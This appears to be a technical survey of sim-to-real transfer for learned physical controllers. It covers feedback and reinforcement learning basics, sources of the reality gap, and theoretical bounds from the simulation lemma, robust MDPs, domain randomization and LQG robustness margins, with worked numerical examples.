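# Simulator fidelity and sim-to-real transfer for learned physical controllers

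## Training a controller in a simulator and running it on real equipment

A controller is the part of a machine that reads its sensors and computes the next command for its motors, valves or magnets. Engineers used to write nearly all controllers by hand, but many now come from trial and error in a simulator. A learning program sends commands to a simulated copy of the equipment, keeps what works, and after millions of attempts produces a controller for the real equipment. Researchers and companies have used such controllers on walking robots, the cooling systems of buildings and experimental fusion reactors. However, no simulator behaves exactly like the real equipment, and some of this equipment can hurt people or destroy itself. How far success in simulation justifies trusting a controller to run the real equipment is still an open question.

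### Feedback and the PID loop

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the *plant*. It could be a robot, a chiller or a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines fusion plasma with magnetic fields. A heated room is also a plant, and its thermostat is one of the simplest controllers. The thermostat compares the measured temperature with the setting, then turns the heater on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. This loop from measurement to command to new measurement is called feedback, and it needs no model of the room. However, the heater stays hot after it switches off, so the temperature swings around the setting.

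Industry's standard refinement is the PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative). Write $e(t)$ for the error, meaning the setting minus the measurement. The command is then

$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term adds heating in proportion to the present error. On its own, it leaves the room short of the target temperature. If each degree of error adds 500 watts of heating, and the room loses 1,000 watts at 18 °C, a loop set to 20 °C will hold the room at 18 °C. The integral term removes that offset, because the accumulated error keeps growing until the present error is gone. The derivative term reduces the heating when the error is shrinking fast. Once an engineer has tuned three numbers, the loop can handle many disturbances that nobody modelled, such as an open window or a room full of guests. A conventional controller like this,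 which works without learning, is a *base controller*.

Feedback control is vulnerable to delay. If a command takes effect late, the correction also comes late and may push the plant in the direction it is already moving. A loop that makes large, delayed corrections oscillates, and the oscillations can grow.

### Reinforcement learning

A *policy* is a function from sensor readings to commands. A PID loop is a policy with three adjustable numbers. A learned policy is usually a neural network with many thousands, too many to tune by hand, and reinforcement learning sets them by trial and error. The designer writes a *reward*, a number that scores each step (minus the temperature error, say, minus a charge for energy). The program runs the policy for an *episode*, from some starting condition to a time limit or a failure, and adds the rewards $r_t$ into a *return*. It then adjusts the network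 towards a higher expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

and repeats. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. For a controller that acts 100 times a second, damage that appears ten seconds later has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight, which is worth knowing before anyone trains a controller for a plant that fails slowly.

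The mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of the next state, a reward and a discount factor. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that "Markov" means the present state contains everything relevant to the future. A designer who knows the transition rule and can list all the states can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Designers use trial and error when either condition is not met.

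Sensors rarely measure the full state of a real plant. No sensor measures the friction in a gearbox or the temperature at every point of a building. The *partially observed* version of the process (POMDP) therefore adds a sensor model $O(z \mid s)$, the probability of a reading $z$ in state $s$. The policy then acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over states inferred from past readings and commands. In practice, engineers seldom compute beliefs and instead give the policy a short history of readings or use a network with internal memory.

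### Why the training happens in simulation

Learning this way takes many attempts, a lot of them bad. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions before it walks stably. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that this would take months of continuous operation on hardware, with mechanical wear, catastrophic failures and someone always present to reset the robot. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) also cites the consequences of harmful actions as a reason training is mostly done in simulators. An untrained policy issues more or less random commands, so few operators would let one control a chiller plant, let alone a tokamak.

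Simulated attempts take less time than real ones, and a simulated fall doesn't damage equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how the simulator Isaac Gym runs physics and learning on the same graphics processor, which made it 100 to 1,000 times faster than older pipelines and cut the training of a four-legged walker to minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) gives a training time of 15 minutes for humanoids. An engineer can also restart a simulation from the identical state with one friction coefficient changed, and can record contact forces that no real sensor would measure.

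*Zero-shot transfer* means running the finished policy on the plant with no further training. *Physical AI* points out that the term usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target hardware. Real measurements may still have been used to fit the simulator, scan the scene, train the vision system or choose which saved version to deploy. The monograph cites camera-guided robot policies trained entirely on data from SplatSim, a system that renders realistic simulated scenes. They averaged 86.25% success on real hardware zero-shot, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

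### The reality gap and the performance gap

People use "the sim-to-real gap" for two different quantities, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate. The *reality gap* is a difference between two worlds, the simulated decision process $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. Its main parts compare their transition rules and their sensor models:

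$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In words: go through the states that the real plant visits ($\mathcal{S}_r$), work out at each one how differently the simulator would have moved or what its sensors would have read, and average. The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy:

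$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r,\pi) = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|$$

Aljalbout and colleagues make a small performance gap between simulation and reality the goal of transfer, and hold that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary for it. Taken literally, this goal is too weak, because a policy must also perform well on the real equipment. A policy that fails equally in simulation and on the equipment has a gap of zero. The gap is also an absolute value, so it treats doing better on the equipment than in simulation the same as doing worse by the same amount.

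One of the two gaps can be large while the other is small. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial that accompanies a family of control software, has an example small enough to check by hand. In it, a simulator's output $x$ responds to the command $u$ by $dx/dt = -x + 100u$. The policy is very simple, $u = r - x$, where $r$ is the setpoint. In simulation, the output settles at 99% of the setpoint within a few hundredths of a second.

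Suppose that the real plant has two further lags of 25 milliseconds each, for example one in an amplifier and one in a valve. If the simulator and the real plant receive the same step command without feedback, their response curves nearly coincide, and some measurement noise would make them very hard to tell apart. When the loop is closed, the real plant becomes unstable. It oscillates about seven times a second and the swings double in size roughly every half second, so the performance gap grows without limit even though the open-loop comparison showed only a small reality gap.

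Now suppose that the plant obeys $dx/dt = +x + 100u$ instead. Without feedback, this plant's state grows exponentially while the simulated one settles, so the simulator would look unfaithful to anyone comparing recordings. Under the same policy, the plant settles at 101% of the setpoint, just as fast as the simulated one, because the feedback is much larger than the term that the simulator got wrong. Control theorists compare how systems behave under feedback using a distance called the ν-gap, which ranges from 0 to 1. JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.02 for this pair and 0.89 for the earlier pair, which looked alike. The instability in the earlier pair was due as much to the policy as to the simulator, since the plant with the extra lags behaves well with a fifth of the feedback gain.

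### Where the mismatch comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen sources of the reality gap in robots, and many have counterparts in other controlled systems. The most obvious source is physics that the simulator leaves out. Most robot simulators model parts as perfectly rigid, but real frames bend and vibrate under load. Few simulators include a battery, whose voltage sags when the load jumps. Motor torque scales with that voltage, so a robot that accelerates hard gets less torque than the same command produced in training.

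Wrong parameters are a milder fault than missing physics. The simulator has the right equation but a wrong number in it, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and the machine typically overshoots or undershoots. Engineers can often correct this by fitting the simulator to measurements (system identification). However, no choice of numbers can repair a model that omits a physical effect, such as the twisting of a cable (an example from *Physical AI*).

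Numerical integration adds its own errors, because a computer advances time in steps and small errors at each step accumulate over a long task. The loop in the example is stable under the simulator's own equation, but it diverges when a computer advances it by the simplest rule (Euler's method) in steps longer than about 20 milliseconds. Shorter steps prevent this but take more computing time.

Contact between solid bodies is hard to simulate. Real surfaces deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators use point contacts and springs instead to run faster, so a gripper that holds an object in simulation may let it slip in reality.

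In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly unless the programmer explicitly adds a delay. Real motors lag, have dead zones and play in the gears, and run through vendor firmware whose filters and rate limits the user often cannot inspect. Communication links add delays and lose packets. These differences cause jerky or unstable motion, especially at high speed, for the same reason that two 25-millisecond lags made the control loop fail in the example.

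Simulated sensors tend to have simple random noise of a fixed size. Real sensor errors vary with temperature, motion and surface, and persist from one reading to the next, so a policy adapted to simulated noise may fail on them. Wear and heat also change the equipment after the simulator is finished. Performance drifts, or a machine that passed its tests starts to vibrate, and engineers have to repeat the measurements they made at commissioning of the gap between the simulator and the equipment.

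Real installations have protective mechanisms, such as virtual walls that confine a robot arm, but developers commonly leave them out of the simulator. When one of these mechanisms activates, the plant behaves in a way that the policy's training did not cover. This omission matters most for hazardous plants.

How a simulated motion looks is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that simplified contacts and coarse time steps can produce motions that look plausible but are dynamically inconsistent with what the robot would do.

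### Why an optimizer finds the simulator's errors

Training searches for whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from a real improvement or from an error in the simulator. Simulator errors therefore do more harm than they would if training ran into them at random. Typical examples in *Physical AI* are bodies that pass slightly through each other, spurious kicks from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. A policy that depends on such an error loses its advantage on the real equipment and may damage it.

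Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical reason to expect this. They treat the simulator's parameters $\xi$ (masses, friction coefficients, delays) as uncertain. Training maximizes $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$, the average score of a policy with parameters $\theta$ over $n$ sampled versions of the simulator. Their *simulation optimization bias* is

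$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\geq\; 0.$$

The first term is what the winning policy appears to score, and the second is what the best possible policy would score over all versions. The difference is never negative, even when the parameter errors average out to zero.

When several policies are compared in a simulator, the highest score is biased upward even if each individual score is unbiased, and the bias grows as more policies are compared. Suppose two policies are both worth 10 points, and the simulator independently scores each one point too high or too low with equal odds. The higher score is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5. With ten such policies, the highest score averages 10.998.

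The bias shrinks, in expectation, as $n$ grows, which is one argument for training over many simulator variants (domain randomization). The proof applies when the plant is drawn from the same distribution as the training variants, so it does not cover an effect missing from all of them, such as the sagging battery. For purely numerical errors, *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of the successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or slightly altered contacts, and discarding any that stop working. This check takes little compute, but it will not expose missing physics, because solving the equations more accurately does not add effects they leave out.

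### Fidelity for a task

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches the plant's, and a claim about it means little unless it specifies which quantities have to match. Rigid-body physics is enough for most walking robots but not for folding cloth. *Physical AI* proposes a test based on the task: if a slipping grasp or a jammed peg would call for a different command, the simulator has to produce that event too. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, softens contacts slightly to keep its calculations smooth. For a rubber fingertip, calibrated softness can be more realistic than perfect rigidity, but in a tight insertion, softened contact can let the simulated peg slide in where the real one would jam.

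A simulator that is more accurate overall does not necessarily produce a better controller. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one study in which a learned model that was accurate mainly near high-scoring behaviour beat a uniformly accurate one, and another in which simulator parameters chosen for control performance beat the physically most likely ones. Such choices can improve ordinary performance, but a model that is accurate mostly where things go well may be least accurate when a hazardous plant approaches its limits. A simulator that predicts normal operation therefore needs separate justification before anyone uses it to predict accidents.

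### What each kind of evidence can show

Engineers cannot show that a simulator's fit is accurate using the recordings they fitted it to, or certify a policy using the trials they used to pick it. *Physical AI* states both points firmly, and they apply to every experiment on hardware.

Mathematical theory gives bounds on the loss of performance for plants within a stated set of models, but it cannot show that a real plant belongs to that set. Robot experiments can isolate which training method helped, though mostly on machines that are cheap to repair or replace. Plasma experiments test the approach on a plant where mistakes are expensive, but a successful discharge is evidence mainly about that machine and operating range. Field trials in buildings cover ordinary operation over longer periods, but weather and occupancy change along with the controller, so their effects are hard to separate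 from the controller's.

In a paired test, the same policies run in the simulator and on hardware, which directly measures how well one score predicts the other for those policies under those conditions. Case reports describe how failures happen but not how often. Engineers can use reliability arguments to work out how much trouble-free running a claimed failure rate requires, and what a formal proof or a backup controller can contribute when nobody can run the plant that long. Regulatory requirements specify what evidence an authority will accept, but that evidence may not be sufficient.

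## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the simulator is wrong

Mathematical guarantees for simulator-trained policies start from an assumed limit on the simulator's error and bound how much return the policy can lose on the physical system. Engineers still have to judge whether that loss is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the return of one policy in two Markov decision processes, here the simulator and the plant, which have the same states, commands and rewards but different transition probabilities.

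The lemma measures that difference by the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a valve has a 3% chance of sticking at the next step in the simulator and a 4% chance in reality, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and command, and each step's reward lies between 0 and $R$.

Write $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{real}}(s)$ for the policy's expected return from state $s$. Each is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state $s'$. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference:

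$$V_{\text{real}}(s)-V_{\text{sim}}(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[V_{\text{real}}(s')-V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\Big)$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference at any state. The expectation of $V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}$ is then at most $\Delta$. The large bracket holds two averages of the same function, $V_{\text{sim}}$, which lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes such an average by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. So $\Delta \leq \gamma\Delta + \gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

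$$G_{\text{perf}} \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The square is there because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards and the error can recur at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 99. Every policy's return lies between 0 and 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing even when the simulator places 99% of the probability correctly at every step. Reducing the bound to 1 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001.

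Some of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion charges a fresh $\varepsilon$ at every step, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps. When the rewards match, the bound becomes

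$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 49.75 for the same numbers.

Nobody can improve on that bound without further assumptions, because a simple machine reaches it. The machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and the discount factor is 0.99. In the simulator it runs forever and returns 100. The real machine has a 1% chance per step of shutting down permanently, which the simulator leaves out, so its return is $1/(1-0.99\times 0.99)$, or about 50. A 50-step comparison of the two would show no difference 61% of the time.

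Training adds a further loss, because the policy that is best in the simulator may not be best on the plant. Lobel and Parr show that it falls short of the plant's best policy by at most twice the gap for a fixed policy, here 99.5 points out of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that improvements must come from how one trains the simulator, because further analysis cannot tighten the bound on the gap.

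*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states the policy visits in the simulator and the commands it gives there. Errors elsewhere then don't affect the guarantee. However, the engineer has to measure the plant in those same states to know the error, and each further round of training changes which states the policy visits.

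Two of the lemma's assumptions fit physical equipment badly. First, it measures error by total variation, which ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a deterministic simulator predicts 20.00 °C and the room reaches 20.01 °C, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the original bound becomes 9,900 points out of 100. Lobel and Parr mention related work that avoids this by assuming smooth dynamics and measuring how far apart the predictions are. Second, the lemma assumes that the simulator and the plant have the same states. In JuliaControl's example, the plant has two extra 25-millisecond lags, so its next output depends on internal states that the simulator lacks, and $\varepsilon$ has no clear meaning.

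### Planning for the worst model in a set

A designer who doubts one model can plan for many. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and in practice people often estimate these badly. A *robust Markov decision process* therefore replaces the single transition rule by an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ of rules that the designer is prepared to believe, and scores each policy by the worst of them:

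$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{T \in \mathcal{U}}\; J(\pi, T)$$

If the plant's true rule is in $\mathcal{U}$, the policy earns at least this value on it.

A small example, again with $\gamma = 0.99$, shows how much the choice of criterion matters. An operator can run a machine at setting A, which earns 1 per step, or at setting B, which earns 0.8. At either setting the machine may trip (shut itself down), which ends all reward. The trip probability per step is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.006 at A, and between 0.001 and 0.002 at B. A setting that earns $r$ per step with trip probability $q$ has an expected return of $r/(1-\gamma(1-q))$.

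| Trip probability assumed | Return at A | Return at B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the range | 91.0 | 72.8 |
| Uniform average over the range | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Highest in the range | 62.7 | 66.8 |

Designers who trust an optimistic simulator or average over simulators drawn uniformly from the range pick A. Only a designer who optimizes for the worst case picks B. Choosing B over A gains 4.1 points if both settings are at their worst and loses 18.2 if both are at their best. That seems like a large possible loss to accept for a small possible gain, as long as a trip does no harm beyond lost production.

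If a trip also damages the machine, the designer can include that damage in the reward. With a penalty of 50 at the step when a trip happens, B wins on the uniform average too, by 63.2 to 62.6. Setting this penalty correctly provides some of the caution that people seek from worst-case planning.

### The robust Bellman equation

Most problems have many states and a choice at each, so nobody can compare policies one by one as in the table. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, shows when a step-by-step calculation works. The calculation treats the uncertainty as an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most. For each state $s$ and command $a$ the opponent has a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of next-state distributions to pick from. In the discounted case, the best worst-case value satisfies

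$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

A program solves this by starting from any guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the result as the new $V$. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The only added work compared with an ordinary decision process is computing the inner minimum. Some uncertainty sets are built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. For these sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that the worst-case complexity stays the same, so robustness adds practically no computation.

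*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sets of all distributions within a total variation distance $\sigma$ of a nominal one. The opponent's best move is then to shift a share $\sigma$ of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. For the machine that never shuts down in the simulator, a radius of 0.01 lets the opponent send 1% of the probability to shutdown at every step. The robust value is then about 50, the same as the real machine earned. The designer learns this before anyone switches the real machine on, and can look for a policy that does better.

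### Rectangularity and its price

The equation handles each state separately, which is valid only if the opponent's pick at one state and command does not restrict any other pick. Iyengar calls this property *rectangularity* because the set of models is then a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes two forms. In an *sa-rectangular* set, the opponent picks separately for each pair of state and command. In an *s-rectangular* set, only picks at different states must be independent, so the picks for different commands at the same state may constrain each other.

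Physical uncertainty usually lacks this independence. A robot's unknown friction coefficient is a single number that affects every state at once. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step with high friction and 0.5 with low friction while it accelerates, and the reverse while it coasts. If it spends half its time on each, it averages 0.75 per step whether friction is high or low. Rectangularity allows a worst case with low friction during acceleration and high friction during coasting, which lowers the average to 0.5. The policy then has to guard against a combination that no real robot has. Iyengar warned that rectangularity is not always appropriate and is particularly troublesome over infinite horizons, though less so for policies that keep no memory. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) states that researchers have looked for weaker forms of rectangularity because it leads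 to overly conservative policies.

Without the rectangularity assumption, even evaluating one fixed policy is intractable. Grand-Clément's notes prove this with an example in which the states are cities, the permitted transitions are roads, and the policy earns 1 each time it is in its home city. An opponent chooses the travel probabilities to keep the policy away from home, but the probabilities out of each city must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities into it. This rule ties the states together, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. It also means that the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of cities $n$. The return can then be as low as $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if every trip home takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round tour that visits every city once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore settle whether such a tour exists,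 an NP-hard problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Even approximating the worst case is NP-hard in general, according to a proof cited in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that without rectangularity, repeated sweeps lose the shrinking error that makes them converge. Dynamic programming can handle some non-rectangular sets, such as those in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions. However, Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that such sets do not give a genuinely different assessment of a policy's performance. A designer who wants to treat friction as one unknown number generally has to give up the exact calculation and search for bad cases by sampling, which can miss the worst one.

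The s-rectangular form has its own practical drawback, because the best policy may have to randomize. In a two-state example in Grand-Clément's notes, the optimal policy takes one command with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 73%, and the other command the rest of the time. Grand-Clément asks how one would explain such a policy to practitioners. An operator of a hazardous plant would also have to accept that identical situations can produce different commands.

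### How many samples a robust policy needs

In practice the program has to estimate the nominal distribution from samples. Researchers in *distributionally robust* reinforcement learning study how many samples it takes to find a nearly optimal worst-case policy. For an ordinary decision process, the best possible methods need on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$ samples for each pair of state and command, where $\eta$ is the tolerated error in the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1 point, that is about a million samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

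*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more samples than this when the set is small. The radius has to be below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the smallest positive transition probability, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it can be at most 0.0001. In the example of the two settings, a KL radius of 0.0001 lets a trip probability of 0.001 rise to about 0.0015. The radius would have to be almost 60 times as large for the probability to reach 0.006, the value that made setting A the worse choice. At very large radii, the opponent can force the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, and the number of samples it needs depends on how rare the rarest one is.

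A KL set excludes any model that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability in the nominal model, because the divergence is then infinite. This matters a good deal for hazardous plants. If the simulated plant never shuts down, a KL set around the simulator contains no plant that can, however large the radius. A total variation set does contain plants that can shut down, provided that the state space includes shutdown.

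Discounting is a poor fit for most plants that run for months, so two other papers use the long-run average reward. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives bounds for systems that forget their starting state at a uniform rate under every policy, provided the uncertainty is limited. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches the best possible rate for sa-rectangular total variation sets. The average reward would not help the operator choose between settings A and B, because the plant eventually trips under both and earns nothing afterwards, so both averages are zero. The results are more relevant to plants that restart after a trip.

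Both average-reward papers also assume that the program can request a sample from any state under any command. A simulator allows that, but no operator would put a tokamak into every possible state. In sim-to-real work, these sample counts therefore measure the computing needed to solve the robust problem around a given simulator, not how large the uncertainty set should be.

### Averaging over many simulators

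Domain randomization optimizes the average return over simulator variants rather than the worst return. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses an idealized version in which the simulator is a set of $M$ decision processes, one of which is the plant. Training finds the policy with the highest average return when each episode draws one of these processes at random. The paper bounds how far this policy's return on the plant falls below the return of the best policy for the plant. The performance gap instead compares a single policy's returns in the simulator and on the plant.

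Suppose some policy has a shortfall of at most $C$ on each of the $M$ processes. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its shortfalls sum to at most $MC$. No shortfall is negative, so each one, including the one on the plant, is at most $MC$. To complete the argument, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that keeps $C$ small by learning, as it runs, which process it is in.

That policy needs memory, and an example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much memory can help. Suppose an installer may have wired a valve backwards, swapping "open" and "close", and the right command earns a reward of 1 every second step. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than pick at random, which returns 24.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that tries one command and then sticks with whichever command works returns 49.3, out of a possible 49.7. If the set also includes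 valves that respond at random, the advantage disappears, because past responses then don't help predict the next one. For s-rectangular sets that are convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members, Grand-Clément proves that there is always an optimal policy without memory.

For episodes of $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, Chen and colleagues' bound on the shortfall is of order

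$$D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)},$$

where $D$ is the *diameter*, the number of steps that it takes on average to get from any state to any other by the quickest policy. The shortfall per step therefore vanishes as episodes get longer. If the processes are clearly distinguishable, the total grows only as a power of $\log H$. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of simulators no policy can avoid a shortfall of order $\sqrt{DMH}$.

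These guarantees are informative only for very long runs. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, the bound for 100 simulators and a diameter of 10 steps falls below the trivial value $H$ only after 100 million steps. A controller that acts 100 times a second would need nearly twelve days to take that many steps.

For a continuous range of simulators, the bound also grows in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the plant. If ten independent parameters each have to fall within a particular tenth of their range, that probability is one in ten billion. Wider ranges are more likely to include the plant, but each draw is less likely to land near it. The experiments in the next section show that robots trained this way often do far better than the bound suggests, so it can hardly be the main explanation for their success. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement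 Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole balanced on a cart, all known bounds for domain randomization also appear to require, at a minimum, that the number of possible commands be finite. Most robots take commands from a continuous range.

Finite diameter is the most important assumption for hazardous equipment. It requires that the controller can always get back to any state, so that a mistake made while identifying the plant wastes only time. A permanent trip or a cracked vessel violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues prove that without it the shortfall can be proportional to $H$, which matches the worst policy's shortfall up to a constant factor.

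Satisfying a safety constraint on average over randomized simulators also does not guarantee safety on the real system, as *SPiDR* (2025) notes. This method for transfer under safety constraints counts constraint costs, such as time spent beyond a limit, separately from return, and trains against a pessimistic upper bound on the real cost. The separate count is sensible because rare events barely change discounted return. A controller that acts 100 times a second and trips once in a million steps will trip about every three hours, yet at $\gamma = 0.99$ those trips lower its return only from 100 to 99.99. Even a tight bound on lost return can therefore give very little information about the probability of rare failures.

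### Optimal controllers without safety margins

Control engineers faced a related problem decades earlier, with controllers they could write down exactly. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic in the deviations and the control effort. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements and a fixed set of gains to turn the estimate into a command.

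Engineers use a feedback loop's margins to judge how much model error it can tolerate. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) defines the gain margin as the change in the loop's gain that makes it unstable, and the phase margin as the corresponding shift in timing at a given frequency. When sensors measure the whole state, so no filter is needed, the loop with the optimal controller is guaranteed to stay stable if the plant's gain drops by almost half or if the phase shifts by less than 60 degrees.

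Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what guarantee survives once the filter is in the loop. The whole abstract reads "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two states, one command and one sensor. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and $\sigma$ the strength of the random disturbances. The loop becomes unstable if the plant responds to commands more strongly than the model by a fraction greater than

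$$\frac{1}{\big(2+\sqrt{4+q}\big)\big(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\big)}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1$ that is 5.6%, and with both at 1,000 it is 0.09%. It never exceeds 6.25% for any positive weights. This plant is unstable without control, but Doyle adds that stable plants can have the same defect. He concludes that designers have to test the margins of each design.

A counterexample refutes the idea that the best controller for a model must tolerate small errors in that model, but it does not show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. Simulator-trained policies often face the same kind of problem, since they act on noisy, partial measurements and training optimizes them for the simulator. A high simulated return therefore does not guarantee a robustness margin either, unless training varied the plant or someone measured the margin afterwards.

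Measuring stability margins one loop at a time can mislead. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a system with two loops for which a classical diagram indicates an unlimited upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees. But a slight change in the plant makes the system unstable, because the loops are strongly coupled in a way the diagram does not show. To avoid this mistake, engineers can compute, at every frequency, a number that measures how far the whole system is from instability. If this number never falls below some $\alpha$ smaller than 1, the system stays stable when the gains of all loops vary at the same time by any factors between $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the factors can be anywhere between 2/3 and 2. This guarantee applies to linear systems. An engineer can linearize a neural network around an operating point and do the same calculation, but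 the result holds only near that point.

### Whether the plant is in the set

The guarantees for robust policies and for domain randomization assume that the plant belongs to a stated set, which no theorem about the set can establish. In the example of the two settings, B's guaranteed return of 66.8 was calculated correctly, but it assumed a trip probability of at most 0.002. If the true probability is 0.005, the guarantee does not apply and B returns 53.5.

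Iyengar builds uncertainty sets from confidence regions around estimated probabilities, so the designer can choose the confidence level. Grand-Clément's notes state that the policy achieves at least the worst-case return on the true plant with at least the probability that the set contains that plant. A 95% confidence region therefore gives a 95% guarantee, but only against sampling error from limited data. It assumes that the data came from the plant in its present condition, that they cover the states the policy will visit, and that the model's list of states is complete. In practice, wear changes the plant after the data are recorded, operators avoid recording data near dangerous limits, and hidden lags make the list of states incomplete.

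Most theories of domain randomization assume that the real system belongs to the set of simulated systems used in training. Chen and colleagues assume this outright, as does *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which studies randomization informed by previously recorded data. *SPiDR* cites earlier successful transfers on several robots as a sign that the simulators are faithful, which is an argument from experience rather than a proof.

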